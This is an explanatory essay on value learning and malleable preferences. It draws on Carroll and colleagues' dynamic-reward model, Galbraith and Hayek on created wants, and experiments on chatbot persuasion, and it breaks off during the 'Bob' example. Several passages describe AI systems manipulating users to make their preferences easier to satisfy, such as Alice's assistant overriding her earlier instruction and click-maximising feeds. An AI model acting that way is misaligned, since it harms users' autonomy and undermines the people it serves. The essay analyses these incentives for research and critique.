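# Malleable preferences in value learning: objectives that can be met by changing what people want

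## What it means to aim a machine at a person's preferences

Value learning is the part of AI research that develops systems to infer their objective from what people say, choose or approve, so that nobody has to specify it in full beforehand. The usual target is a person's preferences, meaning roughly what they want and how much. Preferences are malleable, meaning that experience, other people, institutions and machines can all change them. A system that aims to satisfy preferences can therefore succeed either by providing what people already want or by changing their preferences to fit what it provides.

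*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an invented user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Even a well-meaning assistant faces a dilemma, because obeying her now means breaking an instruction she gave for exactly this situation.

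The case gets worse when the assistant is rewarded for how Alice turns out. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. The best policy under that objective is to ignore her first request and support a habit of eating badly. Alice ends up genuinely satisfied, the assistant has made no mistake about her, and she would now endorse what it did. The Alice who made the first request might have been horrified and called it manipulation. This thought experiment is not evidence of how often real assistants behave this way, but it shows that an objective can reward the behaviour without anyone intending it.

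### Preferences, rewards and policies

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, or the disposition to choose and evaluate that expresses the ranking. Everyday examples are small, such as preferring salad to a burger, but AI researchers often mean something much larger. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes preferences over "lotteries over complete futures", which are gambles whose outcomes are entire courses the world might take. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, offers an easier picture, in which a person watches two films of their possible future life and says which they would rather live. Nobody could run this test, but Russell's point is that in many cases it would have an answer, whether or not the person knows it in advance.

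To desire something is to want it, while to prefer something is to want it more than an alternative. Philosophers writing about well-being mostly speak of desires and AI researchers mostly speak of preferences, but for most purposes here the difference is small. Both can be used to build a utility function, which represents a ranking as numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a function exists whenever a person's preferences obey certain axioms. One axiom, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

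On the machine's side the corresponding object is the reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of a system's behaviour. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions in each situation, and the horizon is the number of future steps whose reward the system takes into account. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from numerical feedback, searches for the policy that makes the expected value of this total as large as possible:

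R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … (H terms in all)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action the system takes in it, and H is the horizon. For Alice's assistant, a step might be one meal. If H = 1, only the current order counts, but if H = 1,000, most of a year's meals count, including those Alice will judge after months of using the assistant.

### How a system gets its objective from people

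Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. The idea comes from economics, where a "revealed" preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. Since people make mistakes, researchers usually assume only that they tend to choose well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common version of this assumption, Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of c). The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If a salad is worth 2 to Alice and a burger 1, she chooses at random when β = 0, picks the salad about 73% of the time when β = 1, and picks it more than 99% of the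 time when β = 5. The system runs this calculation backwards. If it assumes that β = 1 and observes 73 salads in 100 orders, it infers that Alice values a salad about one unit more than a burger.

The accuracy of the inference depends on the assumption about Alice's mistakes. In *If We Succeed*, Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose. Tan and colleagues describe a harder version of the problem, taken from work by Armstrong and Mindermann. A person who pursues her preferences can behave exactly like a person who works against the opposite preferences, and favouring simpler explanations is not a reliable way to distinguish them.

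Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces observed behaviour with explicit judgements, and developers have used it widely to train chatbots. Raters see two responses from a language model and pick the better one. From many such comparisons, the developers train a reward model, a second network that scores any response. They often use the same exponential rule as in the previous method, under which a response scoring one unit above its rival should win about 73% of comparisons. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The system's objective is therefore based on the approval of particular people at particular times. Carroll and colleagues point out that raters in the standard comparisons judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

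In assistance games, by contrast, the system never treats its estimate of the objective as final. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out the principles behind these games. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The simplest game has one human and one robot, and the robot's job is to maximise a reward function that only the human knows. The robot begins with a probability for each reward function the human might have and revises these probabilities as the two act. The human may also behave differently because the robot is watching, for instance by demonstrating something to teach it. Because the robot is uncertain what people want, it has no incentive to stop them from switching it off and some reason to let them. It also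 tends to leave alone features of the world whose value it does not know.

In the basic game, the robot is uncertain about the human's reward function, which stays the same from beginning to end, and everything the human does is evidence about it. Later versions allow for people who are unsure of their own preferences, but not for preferences that change. Russell, for example, had deliberately never tasted durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage, so he did not know whether he preferred it to other fruit. Tasting it would settle the matter, and in *Human Compatible* he calls this kind of discovery preference *update*. Preference *change* happens when the preference itself becomes different without any new evidence about what it was, and his extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery. Alice's case might be either. She may have found out that she cares less about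 her health than she had thought, or the assistant may have made her care less, and her later orders for fast food would look the same in both cases.

### Two reasons to care what people prefer

One argument for aiming a machine at a person's preferences is that satisfying them is what makes the person's life go well. Philosophers call this view the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being. A more modest argument is that people usually know a good deal about what is good for them, so their preferences are evidence of it, even though the good itself consists in something else, such as health, friendship or pleasant experience.

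In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which Russell recounts in *Human Compatible*, subjects held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15°C, which is still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, the great majority picked the longer one, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one plus more. If preferences are evidence of how good an experience is, this evidence is misleading, and Kahneman called the choice a mistake produced by memory. Russell is less sure. People don't have to rank experiences by total discomfort, and if they sincerely prefer the trial with the milder ending, a desire-satisfaction theorist can say that the longer trial is better for them.

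Malleability is most damaging to the simplest form of the desire-satisfaction theory, on which a person's life goes better the more of their desires come true. Changing the desire is then as good as changing the world, and may be much easier. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine an extremely capable machine whose goal is to maximise the satisfaction of human desires. They argue that it could probably achieve this goal better by rewiring people to be maximally satisfied while lying quietly on the ground than by building a planet-wide utopia for the preferences people now have. Part of their reason is that people's preferences are incoherent, and no possible world satisfies an incoherent set. Preferences also conflict between people, and the machine could end the conflict by giving everyone the same undemanding wish. Muehlhauser and Helm already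 require that desires actually come true, not merely seem to, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because someone who wants only to lie on the ground, and is lying there, has what they want.

A defender of the theory can reply that people also had desires before the rewiring, and that these went unsatisfied. This seems right, and the same can be said on behalf of the earlier Alice. But the reply requires a rule for weighing desires held at different times, which the simple theory lacks. Muehlhauser and Helm instead recommend amending the theory to count the preferences a person would have under better conditions, such as full information.

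Treating preferences as evidence of what is good for a person makes it easier to explain what went wrong with Alice. Her wish for fast food used to carry some information about what was good for her, all things considered. Once the assistant had talked her out of her worries because doing so raised her satisfaction, the wish mostly reflected that persuasion, just as a thermometer with a match under it mostly measures the heat of the match. In practice, a system whose only data are what Alice says, chooses and approves has no independent way to detect the change, because afterward all three agree. A check would have to rely on something outside her present preferences, and anyone proposing such a check would have to specify what that is.

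Tan and colleagues conclude more broadly that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant instead of following its user's current preferences. They argue that preferences are not fundamental because people construct them from reasons and values. This view would give Alice's assistant a reason not to wear down her resolve, but people are likely to disagree about what a good assistant may do to someone's preferences.

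### The assumption that preferences stay put

The same R appears in every term of the formula for total reward. This is the static-preference assumption, which holds that one reward function describes what the person wants at every step, whatever has happened to them in between. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing alignment methods generally model people this way, and that earlier researchers had admitted the assumption was unrealistic but made only limited attempts to relax it.

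The assumption that a person's reward function R stays fixed is popular because it lets developers pool judgements from January and June as evidence about a single thing, and learn R first and optimise against it months later. Above all, it gives the phrase "the best policy" a definite meaning. If R can shift with the person's state of mind, as Carroll and colleagues model it, the same person may judge different policies best in different states, and the mathematics alone does not determine which judgement should count. This matters little for short, narrow tasks, since a passenger's taste in cabin temperature probably won't change during the drive. It matters more for an assistant that talks with someone every day for years.

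Directing a machine to serve a person's *current* preferences does not protect against the machine changing them, because the new preferences are then the current ones, and the machine serves those. The approach does handle a society whose values change without the machine's influence. Russell claims in *Human Compatible* that his three principles accommodate moral change over the generations, because they direct machines to serve the current preferences of current people and not those of designers who may be long dead.

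It is unclear who first pointed this out, partly because the early warnings concern slightly different problems. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) credits Marcus Hutter with observing in 2005 that an advanced AI rewarded by humans might manipulate or threaten them to get more reward. That warning concerns the people who give the reward, and a threat can work without changing what anyone wants. The philosopher David Chalmers came closer to the present problem in 2010, in a line that Muehlhauser and Helm quote: we must avoid an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values." Hibbard himself had suggested in 2001 that AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and use it as the signal that reinforces the machine's behaviour. By 2014 he thought that such a machine might alter people so that they expressed more happiness.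 He wanted it to judge future outcomes by the values people hold now, so that it would gain nothing by making them "easier to please".

In the best-known statement of the problem, Russell asks in *Human Compatible* why an intelligent machine would deliberately set out to modify human preferences, and answers that it would do so "to make the preferences easier to satisfy." He thinks existing systems already do this, with consequences that include a resurgence of fascism. A social media algorithm that maximises clicks, he argues, does best by changing users so that their clicks become more predictable, and people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted the passage, called the claim bold and surprising, and asked whether there was evidence that recommender systems were changing users in this way. The request was fair,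 because analysing an objective can show that it rewards changing people, but showing that a particular system has done so requires evidence about that system and its users.

Russell also considers the bluntest remedy, a rule that machines must not do anything that changes human preferences. He rejects it as impossible because any experience may change a person's preferences a little, and just having a useful robot in the house is likely to do so.

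## What changes people's preferences, from advertising to chatbots

As Russell says, any experience may change what a person wants, but some change it far more than others. Psychologists and economists have studied the causes for decades, mostly without machines in mind. People tend to grow fond of what they do often. They also pick up tastes from those around them, partly by copying and partly to avoid standing out. Companies spend heavily on advertising to try to make people want their products.

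*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) arranges causes like these in a single diagram, with arrows running both ways between preference and behaviour. People do what they want to do, but they also often do something first and come to prefer it afterwards. On average, they also prefer activities they find easy. The remaining cause is the environment in which people act, including what most others around them do and value. The diagram has no numbers, so nobody could use it to predict how much a particular advertisement or chatbot will change someone's preferences.

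Choosing between things can itself change how much people like them. In an experiment Jack Brehm published in 1956, women rated a set of household products, chose one of two to keep, and then rated the products again. They tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Brehm proposed that people feel uneasy about having turned down something good, and relieve the unease by thinking less of it. More than fifty years later, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings could spread apart without any change in preference. A first rating is imprecise, and the choice gives extra information about which product the woman liked better all along, so her second rating may just be more accurate. Researchers who have since corrected for this still generally find that choosing affects liking. Alice's later orders for fast food are similarly ambiguous, since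 they may reflect a changed preference or reveal one she already had.

### Wants that producers create

Economists encountered a version of the problem in the 1950s in debates about advertising. In his 1958 book *The Affluent Society*, the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that if companies create the wants they satisfy, satisfying those wants may not be much of an achievement. He used the term "dependence effect" for the way wants come to depend on the process that satisfies them. In the chapter *The Dependence Effect*, he imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, or orange squash. If the demons came on their own, the effort to find him the goods would deserve applause. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and trying to quiet them only made them more active, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

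According to Econlib, an economics website, Galbraith accepted that there was a good case for satisfying even wants with bizarre, frivolous or immoral origins. But he argued that a want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it and, above all, was not created by the process of production. He thought a large share of the unsatisfied wants in rich countries failed this test. He concluded that producing more private goods was less urgent than most economists assumed, and that society should put more of its resources into public services.

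Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that people learn most of their wants from others but denied that this makes those wants unimportant. He suggested that without anyone else's example, people would probably want only food, shelter and sex. If learned wants were unimportant, the whole of human culture would be unimportant too. Nobody felt a need for literature before there was any. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen was learned, and schools deliberately teach children such tastes, sometimes employing writers to do it. Few people would conclude that poetry has no value just because a teacher had to create the demand for it.

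This argument shows that a want can matter even if other people caused it. Galbraith can still make a narrower claim, that when a producer creates a want and then satisfies it, the satisfaction alone is no evidence that the producer has made anyone better off. This applies to the poetry teacher as much as to the maker of orange squash. Defending the teacher requires arguing that poetry is worth wanting, or that teaching is a respectable way to create a want, and neither follows from the fact that the pupils now have a want and the means to satisfy it. Even this narrower claim is a problem for developers who judge an AI system by how satisfied its users are.

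Hayek's other argument was that no producer can "deliberately determine" what consumers will want. He conceded that if one could, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity. But he thought each company's advertising was only one influence on a consumer, alongside its rivals' advertising, the example of neighbours and much else, and that producers' efforts were "joint but uncoordinated". He also claimed that even if each consumer faced pressure from only one producer, the more powerful example of other consumers would soon offset the harm.

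That is a factual claim, and Hayek offered no measurements to support it. It was plausible for the advertising of 1961, when a company sent everyone the same message and could not respond to what each person said. An assistant that talks privately with someone every day has less competition for that person's attention during the conversation. If the person's friends use the same assistant, their example may reinforce its influence instead of offsetting it. Whether such an assistant could determine what people want, in Hayek's sense, depends on how large its effects are and how long they last.

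### Habit and the theory of stable tastes

Economists were building habit into formal theories of demand by about 1970. In a simple model of this kind, a person's satisfaction u depends on how far her consumption c exceeds part of what she has grown used to, h:

uₜ = √(cₜ − ½hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ½(cₜ − hₜ)

The subscript t marks the period, and in the second line the habit moves halfway towards current consumption each period. Both values of one half are arbitrary, and a larger fraction in the second line would mean that she forms habits faster.

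Suppose she has watched 10 hours of video a month for long enough that her habit h is also 10. Her satisfaction is √5, or about 2.24. She then doubles her viewing to 20 hours. Her satisfaction rises to √15, or 3.87, in the first month, but over the following months her habit grows to 15, then 17.5, and eventually close to 20, while her satisfaction falls towards √10, or 3.16. If she now goes back to 10 hours, her satisfaction is zero, although the same 10 hours used to give her 2.24.

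Her ranking of options changes as well as her contentment. Suppose she has watched 15 hours of video and has one hour to spare. Another hour of video would add about 0.15 to her satisfaction with the old habit of 10 hours, and about 0.21 with the new habit of 20. If an hour of exercise is worth 0.18 to her in either case, she would have chosen exercise before but now chooses video. Her choice has changed without any argument or new information about video.

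George Stigler and Gary Becker would have said that the same woman's tastes had not changed. In their 1977 article *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, they proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and should explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices, incomes and past experience. In their best-known example, people want the enjoyment of music, which they produce by combining listening time with the skill and experience they have built up from earlier listening. Someone who listens more every year has the same taste for that enjoyment as before, but has become better at producing it. They argued similarly that advertising gives consumers knowledge, real or supposed, about what a product will do for them, but leaves their underlying tastes unchanged.

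The habit equations fit this account unchanged. If h is a stock of past viewing, and one fixed function assigns a satisfaction to every combination of c and h, then a rise in h changes the woman's circumstances but not the function. Stigler and Becker defended their assumption mainly on the grounds that it is useful. An economist who can attribute any puzzling behaviour to a change of taste can explain everything afterwards but predict very little. Without that option, the economist must look for a price, an income or a history that accounts for the behaviour.

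But stable tastes can explain everything if they are general enough. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, considers the objection that only shallow values change while fundamental ones stay fixed, and gives two examples. In the first, someone who likes chocolates wants a yellow box because she believes it contains some, and loses interest when she learns that it is empty. The objection is right here, because only her belief has changed. In the second, Garry sets out to become a lover of poetry and succeeds. A defender of fixed values can say that Garry always wanted pleasure and has found a new source of it. But the defender could have said the same if Garry had come to love chess or gambling, so the appeal to pleasure does not help predict which he will love.

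Ammann raises a related objection to the idea that people's values are already latent in childhood. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to think that only a strong state can keep the peace. If the child's later experiences could lead to either view, Ammann counts the outcome as a genuine change of value. She also argues that people regularly meet situations they had never imagined, and so cannot already have had an attitude to them.

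This dispute matters less to developers of AI systems than one might expect. Under Stigler and Becker's description, an assistant that gets Alice used to fast food has not changed her tastes, but it has still changed the choices and approval it learns from. The description would help if developers could learn the stable utility function behind Alice's choices and use it as the assistant's objective, but they would need to see how she chooses after many different histories, and she has only one.

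### Adopting an outlook that is easier to satisfy

Habits mostly form without anyone intending them. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, consider people who have some say in the matter, because they can adopt the worldview by which they will judge their own experiences. A trait called mindset flexibility fixes how much weight a person gives to the worldview she expects to have, as against the one she has now. In their online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues write the person's problem as a choice of a new worldview α′ that maximises

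(1 − λ) U(α′, z(α′)) + λ U(α, z(α′))

Here α is her present worldview, a number between 0 and 1, and z(α′) is what she will do once she holds the new worldview, α′. The first term evaluates that action by the new worldview and the second by the old. λ is the weight on the old worldview, so a flexible person has a low λ. Bernheim and colleagues prove that the best new worldview is always at an extreme, 0 if α is below a certain threshold and 1 if it is above.

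For example, suppose Dana can take a demanding job or an easy one, and α measures how much she cares about achievement compared with free time. If she cares only about achievement (α = 1), the demanding job is worth 10 to her and the easy one 0. If she cares only about free time (α = 0), the demanding job is worth 0 and the easy one 6. For α between 0 and 1, each job's value is a weighted average of its values at those two extremes. Dana starts at α = 0.3, so by her current preferences the demanding job is worth 3 and the easy one 4.2.

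If Dana is moderately flexible, with λ = 0.5, adopting the achievement outlook and taking the demanding job scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. Adopting the free-time outlook and taking the easy job scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4.2 = 5.1. So she becomes ambitious, takes the job she used to rank second, and is glad she did. If she is more rigid, with λ = 0.9, the first plan scores 3.7 and the second about 4.4, so she takes the easy job.

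In this model, a flexible person gradually comes to adopt whichever outlook her circumstances can satisfy best. If the demanding job gets worse and is worth only 4 to an ambitious person, the first plan scores 2.6 and Dana settles into caring about free time. Philosophers call preferences that people form in response to poor options adaptive preferences. In either case, whoever controls the options can influence which outlook Dana adopts without persuading her of anything. A rule against persuasion would therefore not stop an AI system from changing what people want.

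The calculation depends on comparing satisfaction across worldviews. Ambition wins at first because 10 is more than 6, but each score comes from a different worldview, and we could not tell from Dana's choices under a single worldview whether the two scales match. Bernheim and colleagues offer their theory as a potential explanation of observed behaviour. It describes one way that preferences could follow opportunities, but we would need other evidence to know how often they do.

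### How far chatbots move opinions

Experiments on AI systems mostly measure beliefs, attitudes or values, which are narrower than a person's ranking of whole outcomes. A belief is something a person takes to be true. An attitude is an evaluation of a particular thing, such as a policy. A value is a broad goal, such as achievement or security, that guides choices across many situations. A chatbot that convinces someone that a nuclear power station is safe may change her attitude to building it without changing what she cares about. In Russell's terms, that would be closer to an update than to a change.

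The best measurements are of attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four studies covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and most of them work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the first study, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the policy by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

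The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than the neutral chat did. Members of the public moved them 4.7 points further, and the winners of an online persuasion tournament 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, reached 8.3, although they had picked the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI system that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average rose to 9.7, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with a person.

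Much of the AI system's advantage seems to come from making more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages about as short and as slow as the coached debaters', its lead over them disappeared. The restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and participants were almost no more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. This suggests that the systems changed attitudes largely by giving people new beliefs, some of them mistaken. But a long list of claims may also persuade people who take in none of them, by making the case look strong.

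Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. After a median of ten months, 2,782 people from the three attitude studies re-rated the policies. In this group, the effect of the AI conversation had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human conversations had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. The fourth study measured behaviour by letting people give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked with a professional fundraiser. When the participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect an effect of either conversation.

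These figures are much as Hayek would have expected. Even a persuader that beat world champions did not determine what people thought, and ten months of ordinary life removed about six-sevenths of its effect. However, participants in each study had only a few short conversations, and some of the effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues say the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk with AI, and hundreds of millions of people now do so every week.

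An AI system can also shift people's attitudes without arguing with them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote at least five sentences in an online discussion about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and others had a writing assistant that suggested continuations of their text and was configured to argue for one side. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports that people's texts leaned towards the assistant's side, as did the attitudes they reported afterwards. It also cites later research in which most users of such assistants did not notice the influence and warnings did not reduce it. An interactive assistant also moved attitudes more than the same suggestions did as fixed text.

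Brehm's work on choosing may explain the difference between interactive and fixed suggestions, since accepting a suggestion is an action and people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, offers another explanation. It found that writers shifted from retrieving ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on whatever the assistant presented. A writer who does this may never think of the considerations that would have led her to a different opinion, even though each suggestion she accepts seems reasonable to her.

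### Values and repeated use

There is less evidence about values. Researchers distinguish a person's overall ranking of values, which changes slowly over years, from the priorities active at a particular moment. These momentary priorities shift easily with context and better predict what the person chooses at the time.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether a conversation with a language model changes these momentary priorities when it is not meant to persuade. They gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas from an online advice forum. In one, somebody had to decide whether to take a better-paid, more senior job in another city or stay where their partner wanted to live. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote advice and filled in part of a standard questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how much they resembled the people in a series of short portraits. Before advising on the second dilemma,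 150 of them spent up to ten minutes discussing it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think, but not to recommend an action or advocate any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The main measure was how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Relative to the readers, those who had talked with a model shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points, depending on the model (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, a small-to-medium effect). The shift came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, the group of values concerned with achievement and power, while raw ratings of concern for others hardly fell.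 After the third dilemma, which took most people about six minutes, the difference had almost disappeared.

It is not clear that AI itself caused this. The people who talked with a model spent about four minutes longer on the dilemma than the readers, so extra thinking may account for some of the shift, as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also had no group that discussed the dilemma with another person, and such a conversation might have had the same effect. The researchers suggest that the models passed on a leaning towards the individualist values of rich Western countries, which earlier audits had found in text from such models. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

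The three models, all from rival companies, shifted people in nearly the same direction, and participants' opinion of a model did not predict how far they moved. Hayek's argument depends on rival influences pulling people in different directions, which did not happen here. But the experiment used only three dilemmas, all of which set personal against social interests, and that is a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

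A shift that lasts only minutes can still matter if the person makes the decision during those minutes. It also creates a measurement problem for value learning, because a system that asks about someone's values at the end of a conversation will partly record the effect of the conversation. Rahman and colleagues recommend asking beforehand, independently, or again after a delay.

Some interventions have had longer effects on values and moral judgements. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and others in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgements. Their judgements were still different two weeks later, whereas a neutral chat changed nothing. Rahman and colleagues also cite a 30-minute exercise without AI whose effects on people's values were still detectable after four weeks. Both interventions were designed to produce the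 change, so deliberate attempts to change someone's values seem more likely to have lasting effects than conversations that change them by accident, though differences between the studies make the comparison rough.

All these results come from one conversation or a few. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether personalisation over several days changes how people regard and use AI. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For about a third of them, the chatbot kept no information between sessions. For others, it received summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the rest, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

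Personalisation mostly made little difference. Participants' feeling of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session in every group, or about 0.6 points between the first session and the fifth. Participants also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice, whichever version they had. At the end of the first session, however, people with the personalised versions were less inclined to take its advice than other participants, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. In the group whose chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations, no summaries existed yet, so this effect must have come from the instruction to personalise rather than from knowledge of the user.

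Over the five days, participants also became more accepting of other people's reliance on chatbots. Agreement that it is acceptable to share intimate information with a chatbot rose by 0.74 points on the scale, and agreement that it is acceptable to seek friendship from one rose by 0.47. In two of the three groups, participants said they felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice than before the study. The third group, whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile, showed no such drop. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file of facts seems more like a machine and is therefore less likely to replace a human adviser.

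The study measured these attitudes towards chatbots and advice, but not broader values. Still, they are preferences about whom to turn to, and changing them may lead to more conversations with chatbots and so to more influence. Akbulut and colleagues attribute several of the changes to repeated exposure, but every participant used a chatbot, so they could only compare kinds of chatbot. Five days of answering questions about relationships might alter people's answers even without AI. To measure the effect of exposure, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use no chatbot. To learn whether exposure changes values, they would probably have to follow both groups for months.

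## Why a system that satisfies changing preferences gains by changing them

In June, a father promises his daughter, who wants a pony, that he will give her the pet she wants for Christmas. If the promise means the pet she wants in June, he owes her a pony. If it means whatever pet she wants at Christmas, he can spend the autumn praising goldfish, and he may be able to keep his promise by buying one, which costs much less. Philosophers call the first reading of "the pet she wants" *de re* and the second *de dicto*.

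An instruction to satisfy someone's preferences can set a fixed target, which is what she wants when the system receives the instruction, or a moving target, which is whatever she wants at the time. If the target moves, the system can also act on what she wants. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a short post about AI control, argues that an AI with a moving target should be expected to change the human if it can. The post treats the objective as a long list of possible goals, each with the condition "pursue this one if the human agrees to it". The system then does best if the human agrees to whichever goal the system can achieve most fully.

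A fixed target also has problems, since a girl who has lost interest in ponies would still get one. But most systems that learn from people's reactions as they go have a target closer to what people want at the time.

### A model of a person who can change

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

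Carroll and colleagues extend this to a person whose evaluations can change. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, and it has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world outside the person
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, each written θ, where a cognitive state is whatever fixes how she evaluates things at a given time
- A, the actions available to the system
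- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a reward function for each θ

The important changes are in T and R. T covers θ as well as s, so the system's actions can change the person. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can get different scores depending on θ. Alice would have given a burger a low score when she asked for help with her diet, but she would give it a high score after the assistant had soothed her worries.

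A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues define R_θ informally as the reward function that the best available learning method would infer from a person in state θ. On this definition, someone who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another may have a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count cases like this, or cases where the person has only learned something, but they doubt that any method can reliably separate them from changes in preferences. So when the model implies that a system will change someone's reward function, the change may be in what that person believes.

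Developers can include θ in the state and use one reward function that takes it into account, but they must still decide which θ to use when evaluating a step that changes the person's cognitive state. They must also decide whether a past or possible θ should count. The obvious choice, the current θ, is the one in dispute. Carroll and colleagues prove that once developers have chosen an objective, they can rewrite any DR-MDP as an ordinary Markov decision process. A DR-MDP therefore describes nothing that an ordinary one couldn't, but it makes the choice of θ explicit.

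### Influence, compared with doing nothing

People's preferences change anyway, so a definition of influence needs something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, which is how the person's cognitive state would have developed if the system had done nothing. They write the policy of always doing nothing as π_noop. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the different courses that her cognitive states could take:

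P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that best meets it changes how the person would otherwise have developed. If even one of the best policies does not, there is no incentive in this sense.

By this definition, a system that stops someone from changing her mind influences her as much as one that changes it. The definition doesn't imply that influence is bad. A good maths tutor influences pupils, and people use therapy chatbots because they hope to change.

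An objective can also create an influence incentive when the system gains nothing from influencing people. Suppose developers reward a system only for behaving unpredictably, and its random behaviour happens to unsettle the people around it. Every optimal policy then changes those people, which is enough for an influence incentive. Earlier work by Tom Everitt and others used a narrower concept, under which an incentive exists only if the system could do better by controlling the person's state. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader concept because side effects can be harmful too, though it means that "incentive" is not used quite as most people would expect. In the examples below, however, the system does earn more by changing the person.

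Silence is a clear enough baseline for a chatbot, but a news feed has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, because a feed that ranked items by users' votes would probably show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Whether the same feed counts as influencing its users can depend on which default is chosen.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

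The main example in Carroll and colleagues' paper is about an invented user called Bob. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state, or stays in it. His scores depend on which state he is in:

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
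|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

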